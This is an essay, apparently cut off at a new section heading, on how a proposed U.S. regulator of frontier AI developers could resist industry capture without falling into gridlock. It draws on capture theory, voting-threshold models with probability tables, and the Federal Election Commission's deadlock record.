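# Designing AI oversight bodies to resist capture without gridlock

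## What capture and gridlock are, and how a commission works

A public regulator can fail through regulatory capture or gridlock. A captured regulator consistently favors the interest of the industry it oversees over the public interest. A gridlocked regulator cannot make decisions within its remit because its members tie, cannot gather the votes the law requires, or are too few to act. In the United States, much of the evidence on both comes from regulatory commissions, which are agencies headed by several members who decide by vote.

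*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House was reviewing a proposal for a body to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The designers of such a body have to decide how many members it has, who appoints them, how many votes a decision requires and which companies the body oversees. A choice that makes capture less likely can make gridlock more likely, and vice versa.

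### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry can get coercive power from the state that it cannot get in the market. It can use that power in four ways: to obtain cash subsidies, to control the entry of rivals, to hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and to fix prices. He expected industries to prefer control of entry to cash, since newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not let in a single new trunk line since Congress created it in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew, even though more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

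Stigler also tested the theory with data on truck weight limits. In the early 1930s every state had such limits, and railroads had an interest in keeping them tight. If economic interests shaped the limits, they should have been looser where farms had many trucks, where railroads mostly hauled freight over distances too long for trucks to compete, and where the roads were good. The data fit this prediction, and the three variables together accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But good roads are also a public-interest reason to allow heavier trucks, so the result supports the view that competing interests shaped the limits better than the view that an industry had bought its regulator. Stigler drew the stronger conclusion that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly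 for the industry's benefit. His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the phrase has been associated with his claim ever since.

Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He observed that rules which improve health or safety on balance can still weaken competition. Incumbents can therefore gain even when a regulator is doing its job. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and the bank-safety rules of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

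Stigler held that analysts should deduce a policy's true aims from its actual effects. But almost any regulation leaves some firm better off, so an analyst who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture must first offer a model of the public interest that argument or evidence could refute, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. They must also show that the industry sought this shift, and that its efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

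Much of the famous evidence of capture falls short of proof. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' new federal regulator, because he expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it records only one interested observer's prediction. A century later the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton-dust standard once they complied with it, and presumed that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard could equally have lasted because of inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking, or public support. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the nearest thing to a proven American case, but even there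 they find the evidence of the airlines' own role elusive.

The hardest part of their test is defining the public interest, because people disagree about it. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested a workable way to judge it, using the purposes of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. He and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing the agency. They expect weak capture to be fairly common, and if they are right, better design could recover substantial benefits.

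Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases of capture. That tradeoff seems right for judging an existing agency. But someone designing a new one is trying to lower the risk of capture, and can reasonably worry about industry-serving decisions even without proof of who intended them.

### Influence without bribes

Regulators can come to favor an industry without taking anything from it. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) examines the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis, when US banking agencies generally adopted the positions that banks preferred. Kwak could not establish that the agencies had acted against the public interest as people understood it at the time, because plausible economic arguments favored deregulation. In his explanation, which he calls cultural capture, regulators lean toward people they see as members of their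 own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks.

Capture works through ordinary channels such as lobbying and meetings. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials were often meeting people much like themselves. In early 2011, the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, said that probably more than 90 percent of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

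Kwak's evidence for the psychology comes mostly from experiments. In one of them, players offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. That is decent evidence that people defer to irrelevant status, but only indirect evidence about bank examiners. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. His account of when to expect it is more useful to a designer. When issues are complex and the agency has little capacity to analyze them, he argues, officials rely on how much they trust the person making the argument. Cultural influence does not always favor industry, since people who seek work at the Environmental Protection Agency probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment.

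### Capture that acts and capture that fails to act

Stigler's airlines and truckers wanted regulation because it kept rivals out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They contrast it with corrosive capture, in which firms get a regulator to make its rules weaker, or enforce them less, than the statute intended or the public interest requires. Kwak's chapter contains good candidates for corrosive capture, including the Office of Thrift Supervision's decision to let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital to look sounder than it was. Moss and Carpenter argue that the entry-barrier account has become hard to reconcile with current regulation, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental rules made single-industry regulators less common.

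An AI regulator could suffer either. It might impose a testing requirement so expensive that only the largest developers could meet it, or it might never adopt a dangerous-capability test that those developers disliked. The two need different defenses, because requiring more votes for a decision makes it harder for an industry to obtain an exclusionary rule but easier to block a protective one.

### Gridlock, and inaction that is not failure

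Corrosive capture and gridlock can look the same from outside because the body doesn't act in either case. But under gridlock, the members could not decide even if the industry wanted them to. One cause is deadlock, a vote in which no side reaches the voting threshold (the number of votes needed for a decision), most often because of a tie. Another is the loss of a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for the body to act.

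The Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that resolves disputes between federal employees and their agencies, had no quorum for five years between 2017 and 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm nominees. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) describes how dismissed employees had a constitutional right to a hearing that the board could not give them, while a federal appeals court would not let them sue until they had gone through the board. Their dismissals stood in the meantime. This was the default outcome, the result the law attaches to the absence of a decision, and here it favored the agencies.

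Inaction can also be a good decision. A commission that studies a proposed rule and votes it down has done its job. The same is arguably true of a commission that splits evenly over a weak enforcement case, because the majority requirement is meant to keep a body from using public power until more than half of those voting agree. Quorums similarly help prevent a minority of members from making decisions that the majority would reject, as Bednar and Phillips explain.

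A count of deadlocks overstates failure when it includes proposals that deserved to fail. It can also understate failure, because members may not force votes they expect to lose, and some matters never reach a vote. A body could therefore have few ties and still leave its most important questions open for years. Better evidence of failure includes what the statute required the body to decide, how long the decision took, and whom the delay harmed.

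### Inside a commission

Congress based its commissions on a Progressive Era belief, from around the start of the twentieth century, that several experts deliberating at a distance from party politics would decide better than one official. A typical regulatory commission has five members. The president nominates each member, and the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee. Many commissions have a partisan-balance rule, which limits by law how many members may belong to one party. Members serve fixed terms, five years at the Securities and Exchange Commission and seven at the Federal Trade Commission. The terms are staggered, meaning they expire in different years, so a new president at first has to work with members earlier presidents chose.

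Some members also had for-cause removal protection, so the president could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, found explicit for-cause clauses in the statutes of 23 of 81 federal agencies. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since let presidents dismiss most commissioners at will.

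The president usually also chooses the chair, who in most commissions has far more power than one vote in five would suggest. A decision on a rule typically runs as follows:

1. The chair directs the staff to work on a problem, or not to.
2. The staff research it and draft a text with a recommendation.
3. The chair decides whether the draft goes on the agenda.
4. The other members negotiate over the wording.
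5. The commission votes.

Under the common-law default, a majority of the members is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. In a five-member commission, three members can therefore meet, and two of those three can carry a motion.

The legal scholar Todd Phillips, in *Commission Chairs* (2023), studied the statutes of all federal executive-branch commissions and found this strong-chair arrangement in most of them. Fewer than one in five gave the other members any statutory authority to restrict the chair. The effect was visible at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. In December 2021 its three Democratic directors, who outnumbered the Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams, three to one, tried to issue a request for information over her objection. The agency's staff reported to her, and its general counsel refused to allow publication. She announced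 her resignation later that month. Until then, the majority could vote down her proposals but could not advance its own, an impasse that would not show up in a count of tied votes.

Feinstein and Zaring (2024) see a general decline in collective decision-making. They describe chairs taking control from their colleagues and party-line votes replacing discussion. Their data on 684 current and former commissioners at eleven commissions show that members other than the chair increasingly leave early in their terms.

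### One director instead of several

A single-director agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, needs no quorum and cannot have a tied vote. But according to Datla and Revesz, it gives up deliberation, the institutional memory that staggered terms preserve, and continuity of policy from one president to the next. A commission keeps these advantages but acts more slowly.

Some people may want a commission because it is slow. In December 2011 senators blocked President Obama's nominee to head the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, partly because they wanted a commission to run it instead of a single director. They argued that a commission would produce balanced and predictable rules. Datla and Revesz think the senators probably also disliked the rules they expected from the bureau, which a commission might issue later or never agree on.

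Phillips's findings weaken the standard argument that commissions resist capture better because an industry has to win over a majority instead of one person. An industry that wants a rule to exclude its rivals needs the chair and enough other members to make a majority, but one that wants to stop a rule may need only the chair. If that is right, a strong-chair commission gives real protection against entry-barrier capture but little more than a single director would against corrosive capture. The historical record does not support the standard argument either. Datla and Revesz write that by the 1960s it was clear that the independent agencies suffered from capture and poor decisions just as executive agencies did.

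### Why frontier AI raises both risks

Few companies train frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a single body with prerelease access across every frontier lab, which is practical only because there are so few labs. A few firms with a lot at stake can also organize far more easily than the public can. In 2024, the AI Now Institute warned about the leading AI firms' economic and political power and their increasingly assertive lobbying. But these firms also compete with each other, which may give a regulator some room to act, since a rule that suits one can hurt another.

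The same companies hold most of what a regulator would need to know. Nguyen and colleagues report that outside evaluators see a model at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, and the people able to test frontier capabilities properly increasingly work in the private sector. The science of assessing these systems is not settled. Kwak expected cultural capture in these conditions, where the questions are hard and the agency lacks the capacity to answer them alone. Gridlock also becomes more likely, because members who cannot establish what a test result means can disagree about it in good faith.

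An AI commission would also have to work quickly. Under the plan that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published in July 2026, developers would submit models for review up to thirty days before release. Nguyen and colleagues add that the systems change between measurements, so a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. But commissions can stall for much longer than thirty days. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for Congress, records that the election regulator had too few members to make policy from August 31, 2019 to June 5, 2020, and that in such periods it cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law. That is longer than nine consecutive thirty-day reviews. Such a delay would benefit every company with a model ready if developers could release models without an answer, and companies with models already on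 the market if they could not.

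## How the number of votes required shifts the risk between capture and gridlock

A higher voting threshold makes it harder for both captured and honest members to pass a measure, and easier for them to block one. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether a bad decision would harm the public more than no decision.

### The cost of bad decisions and the cost of deciding

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the classic model of this trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine someone choosing a group's voting rule without knowing which issues will come up or which side they will be on. That person expects others to make some decisions against their interests, and Buchanan and Tullock call the resulting losses external costs. These costs are highest when any single member can act for the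 whole group, fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity. But agreement also takes time and effort, and these decision-making costs rise with the number of votes required. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise fastest as the number of votes required nears unanimity. When a proposal needs nearly every member's vote, each member can hold out for a large share of the benefit because its sponsors have few others to turn to. With a lower requirement, they can replace anyone who asks for too much.

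Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority. They expected a sensible group to use several thresholds, with the highest for decisions that could do individuals the most damage. In their zoning example, a board may need near-consensus among nearby owners to change the permitted use of one property. They also noted that a group can limit such damage without raising the threshold, by making general rules instead of singling people out. By that reasoning, an AI commission that had to apply the same test to every frontier developer would have less need for a supermajority than one that could set different terms for each company.

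Buchanan and Tullock's model fits a regulator badly in one respect. External costs reach zero only if unanimity governs private conduct as well as public decisions, so that a factory owner would need the neighbors' consent before making smoke. A regulator's voting threshold applies only to the regulator's own decisions. If a commission needs all five votes to stop the smoke, one member can block the order and leave the neighbors breathing it. Buchanan and Tullock do count the cost of leaving private conduct alone, but they treat it as a fixed amount to compare with collective action. Their curve, which shows external costs falling as the threshold rises, can therefore make high thresholds look safer than they are for a body whose job is to prevent harm.

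### Simple majority and the status quo

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in slides that share the paper's title, summarizes the setup. Each member counts as +1 for one option, −1 for the other or 0 if indifferent, and the rule turns these numbers into a group result of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. The conditions are:

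- **Decisiveness:** every combination of votes gives exactly one result.
- **Anonymity:** the result does not depend on which member cast which vote.
- **Neutrality:** if every member switched sides, the result would switch too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if the group is tied or already favors an option, and one member moves toward that option, the group favors it.

A supermajority rule breaks neutrality. If a measure needs four votes out of five, three members can block it but not pass it. A law requiring four votes on a six-member commission also breaks neutrality, even though four is the smallest possible majority of six, because a 3–3 vote defeats the proposal. May's model treats that vote as a tie.

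The theorem covers only two options. With three or more, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and avoiding this instability is one reason for a higher threshold. The theorem also doesn't prove that neutrality is worth having. The legal scholar Michael Rappaport argues in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* that a departure from neutrality simply needs a justification. He supports a higher threshold for spending laws because special interests push for them disproportionately. That is reasonable, but where special interests mostly want a regulator to do nothing, the same argument favors making action easier.

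A voting rule also has to specify whether the threshold is a share of the votes cast or of all members. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, gives the example of a 100-member body that votes 40 to 20 while the other 40 members abstain or stay away. The measure passes if the law counts only the votes cast, even with a two-thirds threshold. It fails if the law requires a majority of all members, because abstaining or staying away then has the same effect as voting no. A captured member could therefore help defeat a measure without going on record against it. Vermeule also sees a possible benefit, since the same ambiguity can shield a member from an interest group watching the vote.

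American commissions use both kinds of rule. The National Indian Gaming Commission needs votes from two of its three members to act, however many attend, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs only a majority of those present. Bednar and Phillips found that Congress had set voting rules for just 22 of the 76 commissions they studied. Nine of those rules require a majority of the members present, and five require a fixed number of votes or a majority of all seats.

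The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the concept of a veto player, a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he treats policies as points on a map, with each member preferring whichever point is closer to their own ideal. A policy can replace the status quo only if enough members prefer it. Under simple majority, at least one such policy almost always exists. As the threshold rises, the set of policies that can replace the status quo shrinks, and it can become empty.

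How far apart the members' views are matters as well as how many members there are. A veto player whose views lie between those of two others adds no obstacle, because any change those two both prefer will also suit the one in the middle. So a threshold of four out of five may do little harm when commissioners broadly agree, but paralyze a commission whose members' views are far apart.

### Forcing a measure and blocking one

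Suppose a commission has n members and a measure needs k votes. If the industry has captured at least k members, they can pass a measure it wants. If it has captured at least n − k + 1, they can block a measure it dislikes, because fewer than k members remain to vote for it. These two thresholds add up to n + 1, so raising k by one means the industry must capture one more member to pass a measure but one fewer to block one.

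Now suppose that each member is captured with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least m members are captured is

P(at least m) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = m to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Setting m = k gives the chance of forcing, and setting m = n − k + 1 gives the chance of blocking. For three votes out of five and p = 0.3, the probability is 0.132 that exactly three members are captured, 0.028 for exactly four and 0.002 for all five, which makes 16.3% in total. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, not an estimate for any real commission.

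| Votes required | Captured members needed to force | Chance of forcing | Captured members needed to block | Chance of blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 16.3% | 3 | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 3.1% | 2 | 47.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.2% | 1 | 83.2% |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 7.0% | 3 | 25.6% |

Raising the requirement from three votes to four on a five-member commission cuts the chance that captured members can force a decision by about four-fifths, but almost triples the chance that they can block one. The Federal Election Commission's rule, four votes out of six, falls in between. Blocking takes three captured members, as it does under three of five, but a six-member commission is more likely to have three.

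Requiring a fourth vote helps the public when exactly three of the five members are captured, since they can no longer force a measure through. It hurts the public when exactly two are captured, since they can now block one. If each member has probability p of being captured, and occasions for forcing and blocking come up equally often, the fourth vote is worthwhile only when a forced measure does more than (1 − p)/p times as much harm as a blocked one. That threshold is about 2.3 times for p = 0.3 and nine times for p = 0.1. The case for a supermajority as a defense against capture is therefore weaker when capture is rare, because having two captured members is then much more likely than having three.

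Absences can have an effect similar to changing the threshold. If only three of five members attend and two votes are enough, the chances of forcing and blocking are both 21.6%. If the law still requires three votes, all three members have to agree, so the chance of forcing falls to 2.7% and the chance of blocking rises to 65.7%.

These figures leave out honest disagreement, because they describe only what captured members could do alone. Suppose a protective measure deserves to pass, captured members always oppose it, and each of the others supports it with probability 0.9 because the evidence is hard to read. Each member then votes for it with probability 0.63, and the measure fails 26.7% of the time if it needs three votes out of five and 60.9% of the time if it needs four. Even this modest uncertainty adds more than ten percentage points to the failure rate under either rule. The probability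 of support may be lower than 0.9 for frontier AI, where the science of assessment is unsettled.

### Whether inaction protects the public

A five-member AI commission could operate under either of two laws. An approval law bars a developer from releasing a model until the commission votes to approve it. A stop-order law lets a developer release a model unless the commission votes to stop it. In both cases, a developer wants to release a dangerous model, and the commission's captured members want to help.

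Under the approval law, captured members have to force an approval. Their chance of succeeding is 16.3% if approval takes three votes and 3.1% if it takes four. Under the stop-order law, they only have to block the order, and raising the threshold from three votes to four increases their chance from 16.3% to 47.2%. A supermajority therefore protects against capture only where inaction protects the public. With a simple majority, the captured members' chance is 16.3% under either law, which is what May's neutrality condition means in practice.

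Under the approval law, an established developer might want to keep a rival's safe model off the market, and if approval takes four votes, two captured members can block it. The high threshold therefore protects well against corrosive capture but poorly against entry-barrier capture. Honest members who disagree could also hold up safe models. The stop-order law reverses these risks, because a high threshold there makes it harder to stop a rival and easier to protect a dangerous release.

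One response is to let a minority of members take protective steps. If two votes out of five could stop a release, captured members could prevent a stop only if there were at least four of them, and the chance of that is 3.1%. But any two captured members could stop a competitor's release, and the chance of having at least two is 47.2%.

A weaker version lets the minority delay a decision instead of making the final one. Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* describes a proposed constitutional amendment under which a quarter of the members of either house of Congress could object to a proposed federal regulation, which would then need a majority vote in both houses. The amendment's supporters want to restrain regulators, but an AI commission could use the same device as a safeguard, letting two members suspend a release until the full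 commission votes. A deadline for that vote would limit how long two captured members could hold back a rival company's release.

### When members vote in blocs

The calculation assumes that members are captured independently, but real commissioners often share a party, a professional background and lobbyists. If the same pressure captured either all of them or none, the chances of forcing and of blocking a decision would both be 30% at every threshold, as with a single director.

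Party blocs change the result even without capture. Suppose six members vote in two blocs of three and a measure needs four votes. Neither bloc can pass anything alone, so every measure on which the parties disagree fails. The 25.6% in the table is therefore not useful for such a commission. Buchanan and Tullock likewise wrote that their analysis has little relevance to a society so sharply divided that people can predict its permanent coalitions, because people then know in advance which side each rule will favor.

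Suppose each bloc in the example follows its leader, and each leader is captured independently with probability 0.3. Captured members can force a measure through only if both leaders are captured, which has a probability of 9%. They can block a measure if either leader is captured, which has a probability of 51%. On a five-member commission with blocs of three and two and a simple majority rule, the larger bloc's leader decides everything, so both probabilities are 30%. If the threshold were raised to four, a measure would need both blocs, and the probabilities would return to 9% and 51%. The higher threshold restores some of the protection against forced measures that party discipline had removed, but captured members could then block protective measures about half the time.

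A single rigid member can also have a large effect. Tsebelis points out that if one of six equal parties in a parliament votes against everything, a requirement of four out of six becomes four out of the remaining five. On a commission, one member who opposed every measure would change the figures from those in the table's last row to those for four of five.

The US Senate provides some evidence that thresholds matter in this way. The political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in the amount of major legislation passed when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency and when control was divided. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Since the majority party has seldom had 60 seats, major laws have needed votes from both parties whoever was in control. This is an explanation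 after the fact, and senators are freer to cross party lines than the blocs in the example. But it suggests that a threshold one party cannot reach alone leads to some bipartisan decisions as well as deadlock.

### The arguments over supermajorities at agencies

Supporters of supermajority voting at agencies are often more worried about partisanship than about capture. In *How to dilute political polarization at the SEC*, published in The Hill, Andrew Vollmer, a former deputy general counsel of the Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed that major rules, enforcement decisions and final adjudications should need four of the commission's five votes. Since no party may hold more than three seats, the majority party would need at least one vote from outside it. Vollmer hoped this would prevent reversals like the one in July 2022, when the commission acted to rewrite its 2020 rules on proxy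 advisers, the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote. Some earlier chairs had informally waited for four supporters before calling a vote.

In Law & Liberty's *Preventing Minority Rule by the Administrative State*, the legal scholar John McGinnis calls for a supermajority requirement for new rules that burden citizens. He argues that presidents tend to represent the middle of their own party instead of the middle of the country, so a regulatory agenda can have only minority public support. A supermajority requirement would correct for that by making votes from the other party's commissioners necessary.

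Tsebelis's analysis offers another argument for a higher threshold. Someone who can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can choose the option they like best among those that would pass. A higher threshold leaves a captured chair with fewer such options, though it doesn't stop the chair from keeping a proposal off the agenda.

These proposals give much more weight to harmful decisions than to harmful failures to act. Vollmer's list includes enforcement, where a failed vote usually means no action against the accused firm. By the figures above, requiring a fourth vote would therefore make it easier for captured members to protect a firm. McGinnis's threshold applies to new burdens, so a simple majority could presumably still repeal an old one, which would make protective rules harder to adopt than to remove.

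Vollmer accepts that a supermajority requirement can lead to an impasse that favors the minority. He would therefore let a simple majority pass the proposal after a delay of, say, one year. This seems a sensible compromise for corporate disclosure rules, because it gives the minority a reason to negotiate but not a permanent veto. It would work badly for stop orders on AI models, because the developer could sell the model throughout the delay.

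*Political Design Meets Policy Complexity* (Pongou and Tondji, 2020) quotes Rousseau's advice from 1762 that grave questions should require something close to unanimity and urgent ones a smaller margin. A decision about a dangerous AI model may be both grave and urgent. Pongou and Tondji model a designer who seeks the lowest threshold that still produces stable and efficient policies. When members know too little to rank every option, the right threshold rises with the number of areas of life that a decision affects. When they can rank every option and amend proposals before the final vote, a simple majority is best however complex the decision. The model doesn't include capture, so it cannot settle the question for a regulator, but it suggests that giving commissioners better information may be an alternative to requiring more votes.

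The most general objection is that supermajorities entrench the status quo. Tsebelis contrasts the European Union's Council of Ministers before and after the Single European Act, signed in the 1980s. Before the Act, governments in practice decided unanimously. Once they began to use qualified majorities, they introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. The Act made other changes too, so the lower threshold probably doesn't explain all of this. Tsebelis doesn't regard stability as good or bad in itself, because whether people should want rules that make the status quo hard to change depends on whether they like it.

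Even that advice is harder to apply to frontier AI, because conditions change while a commission deliberates. Under a stop-order law, each release changes what the public is exposed to without any commissioner voting for it, so a voting threshold that keeps the rules stable would not stop the risks from changing.

Congress has rarely required supermajorities. One exception is the seven-seat Federal Reserve Board, which needs five votes for certain actions. Bednar and Phillips note that Congress also lets the governors take those actions by unanimous vote when fewer than five are in office. The board can therefore still act despite those vacancies, but any one of the remaining governors can block it.

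## The Federal Election Commission: four votes out of six

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal limits and disclosure rules on campaign money. No more than three of its six members may belong to the same party, and almost every important decision requires four votes. The commission regulates candidates and parties, including the president who nominates its members and the senators who confirm them. Congress therefore worried less about an industry capturing the commission than about one party capturing it and using it against the other.

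### Why Congress chose an even number

Congress created the commission in 1974, after the Watergate scandal and disputes over fundraising in presidential campaigns. Under the original law, the president, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate each appointed two commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress could not make such appointments. Later that year Congress gave the president all six appointments, subject to Senate confirmation. It also required four votes for investigations, lawsuits, rules and advisory opinions, in which the commission tells someone whether a planned activity would be legal. Each party still has a large say in choosing its own commissioners because party leaders in Congress customarily recommend the nominees, according to Potter and Ravel (2021), two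 former commissioners.

The Committee on House Administration gave the official reasons for the four-vote rule in its report *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1976*. The committee wanted to leave no room for "partisan misuse" in such a sensitive area and expected the rule to produce "mature and considered" decisions. It also noted that Congress could veto the commission's regulations but would have no continuing say in enforcement actions.

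A less flattering account centers on the committee's chairman, Wayne Hays of Ohio. In Attkisson's *Dysfunction at the FEC* (2020), the reform advocate Meredith McGehee says that the Senate's Republican leader proposed five members, but Hays insisted on three from each party so that the commission would tie. The Investigative Reporting Workshop's *FEC takes shape under Hays' watchful eyes* also reports that people who remember Hays hold him responsible. These recollections date from decades later, so they are weaker evidence than the committee's report. But the two accounts could both be true, since a commission that cannot act without votes from both parties is less of a threat to sitting members of Congress.

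### How a complaint moves, and where it can stop

Anyone can start a case by filing a sworn complaint. In October 2010, a complaint accused the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit, of running more than $2 million of political advertisements without reporting or properly labeling them. The group had told the tax authorities that it did not plan to spend money on influencing elections. *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (Ravel, 2017), a report Ravel issued as a Democratic commissioner, describes how the FEC handled the complaint.

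The commission's staff first send the complaint to the accused, who can reply. The nonpartisan general counsel's office then recommends a course of action. Here it recommended finding "reason to believe" that the group had broken the law by not reporting its spending, not labeling its advertisements, and not registering as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors. Such a finding takes four votes and means only that the allegation deserves a closer look. The commissioners agreed unanimously to investigate the missing reports but deadlocked on the labels and the registration.

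The investigation found that the group had spent $4.77 million on political advertisements in 2010, at least 85% of its spending. A consultant described the group's work as campaigning for Republican candidates in key districts. The general counsel again recommended action on the labels and the registration, and the commission split 3–3. A motion to open settlement talks also failed 3–3. The talks would have included the reporting violation that all the commissioners had agreed to investigate. The commission closed the case in 2015 without a penalty. The statute of limitations for such violations is five years, so little or no time remained to try again.

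A case that passes the first vote still has several more ahead. The table follows the steps in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission* (2015).

| Stage | What needs four votes | What a 3–3 vote means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to believe | Taking up the allegation, usually by investigating it | No investigation |
| Probable cause | Finding, after the staff's brief and the accused's reply, that a violation probably occurred | No formal attempt to settle |
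| Settlement | Accepting an agreement and any penalty | No agreement, even if the accused has signed |
| Lawsuit | Suing an accused party who will not settle | No penalty |

The last vote matters because the commission cannot impose a penalty in these cases by itself and has to negotiate one or go to court. Ties at the settlement stage can produce odd results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* showed in 2009. In one case the commission rejected a settlement that the accused group had already signed, and in another it had to refund a former congressional candidate's penalty check.

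The commission handles simpler matters in two other ways. It imposes preset fines for late reports and resolves minor cases through quick negotiation. Deadlocks are rare in these cases, so including them in a count of votes makes the commission look much more harmonious.

### How often the commission deadlocks

The longest series, covering 2003 to 2019, comes from Holman and Winchester's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen. They count split votes as a share of all votes on proposed enforcement actions. The Congressional Research Service instead counts cases, each of which may involve several votes. Ravel's office used both methods, leaving out votes to close a file.

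*Supplemental Responses*, submitted to Congress by three Republican commissioners (Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor), gives figures for April 2019 to May 2023. Its main denominator is the 451 cases that the commissioners discussed in closed meetings, which they hold only for cases where someone initially disagrees. It then adds 168 cases that at least four commissioners resolved in a single vote without a meeting.

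| Count | Period | Denominator | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holman and Winchester: split votes | 2003–2007 | 3,634 enforcement votes | 1.1% |
| | 2008–2012 | 866 enforcement votes | 14.2% |
| | 2013–2019 | 1,954 enforcement votes | 25.7% |
| Congressional Research Service: cases with a deadlock | July 2008–June 2009 | 183 closed cases on the main track | 13.1% |
| | July 2008–June 2009 | 407 enforcement matters on all tracks | 5.9% |
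| | 2014 | Closed cases on the main track | 24.4% |
| Ravel: deadlocked votes | 2006 and 2016 | Substantive votes in cases closed that year | 2.9% and 30% |
| Ravel: cases with at least one deadlock | 2006 and 2016 | Cases closed that year | 4.2% and 37.5% |
| Ravel: cases closed because of a deadlock | 2006 and 2016 | Cases closed that year | 0% and 12.5% |
| Cooksey and colleagues: at least one split vote | April 2019–May 2023 | 451 discussed cases | 64% |
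| | April 2019–May 2023 | 619 cases, including those resolved without a meeting | 46.7% |
| Cooksey and colleagues: every substantive vote split | April 2019–May 2023 | 451 discussed cases | 14% |
| | April 2019–May 2023 | 619 cases, including those resolved without a meeting | 10.3% |

Both 64% and 10% are defensible figures for the commission's deadlock rate in the last of these periods. The 64% includes cases in which a commissioner proposed something that was bound to fail, perhaps to put a preference on record, before the commission agreed on an outcome. The 10% omits cases like the one above, where the commissioners agreed to investigate one allegation but split on everything that mattered afterward.

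The increase over time is harder to dispute. Holman and Winchester count 39 split votes in the first period and 503 in the last, so the rate didn't rise only because the commission held fewer votes. The Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, which defends the structure, says that ties typically make up less than 5% of substantive votes and have only rarely reached 20 to 30%. That may be true of the commission's first three decades, but Holman and Winchester's figure for split enforcement votes was at least 10% in every year from 2008 to 2019.

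Cases in which the professional staff recommended action are probably a better guide to whether the commission can do its job. The Federal Election Commission's *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025) covers cases closed in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The commission approved early settlement talks in 56 of the 77 cases where the general counsel recommended them, but it approved an investigation to gather more facts in only 10 of the 45 where the general counsel recommended one.

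These figures don't show how many refusals were ties and how many were rejections by four or more commissioners. They also leave out open cases, so they may understate the approval rate, because approved investigations take time to finish.

### Whether the rule disables enforcement or prevents abuse

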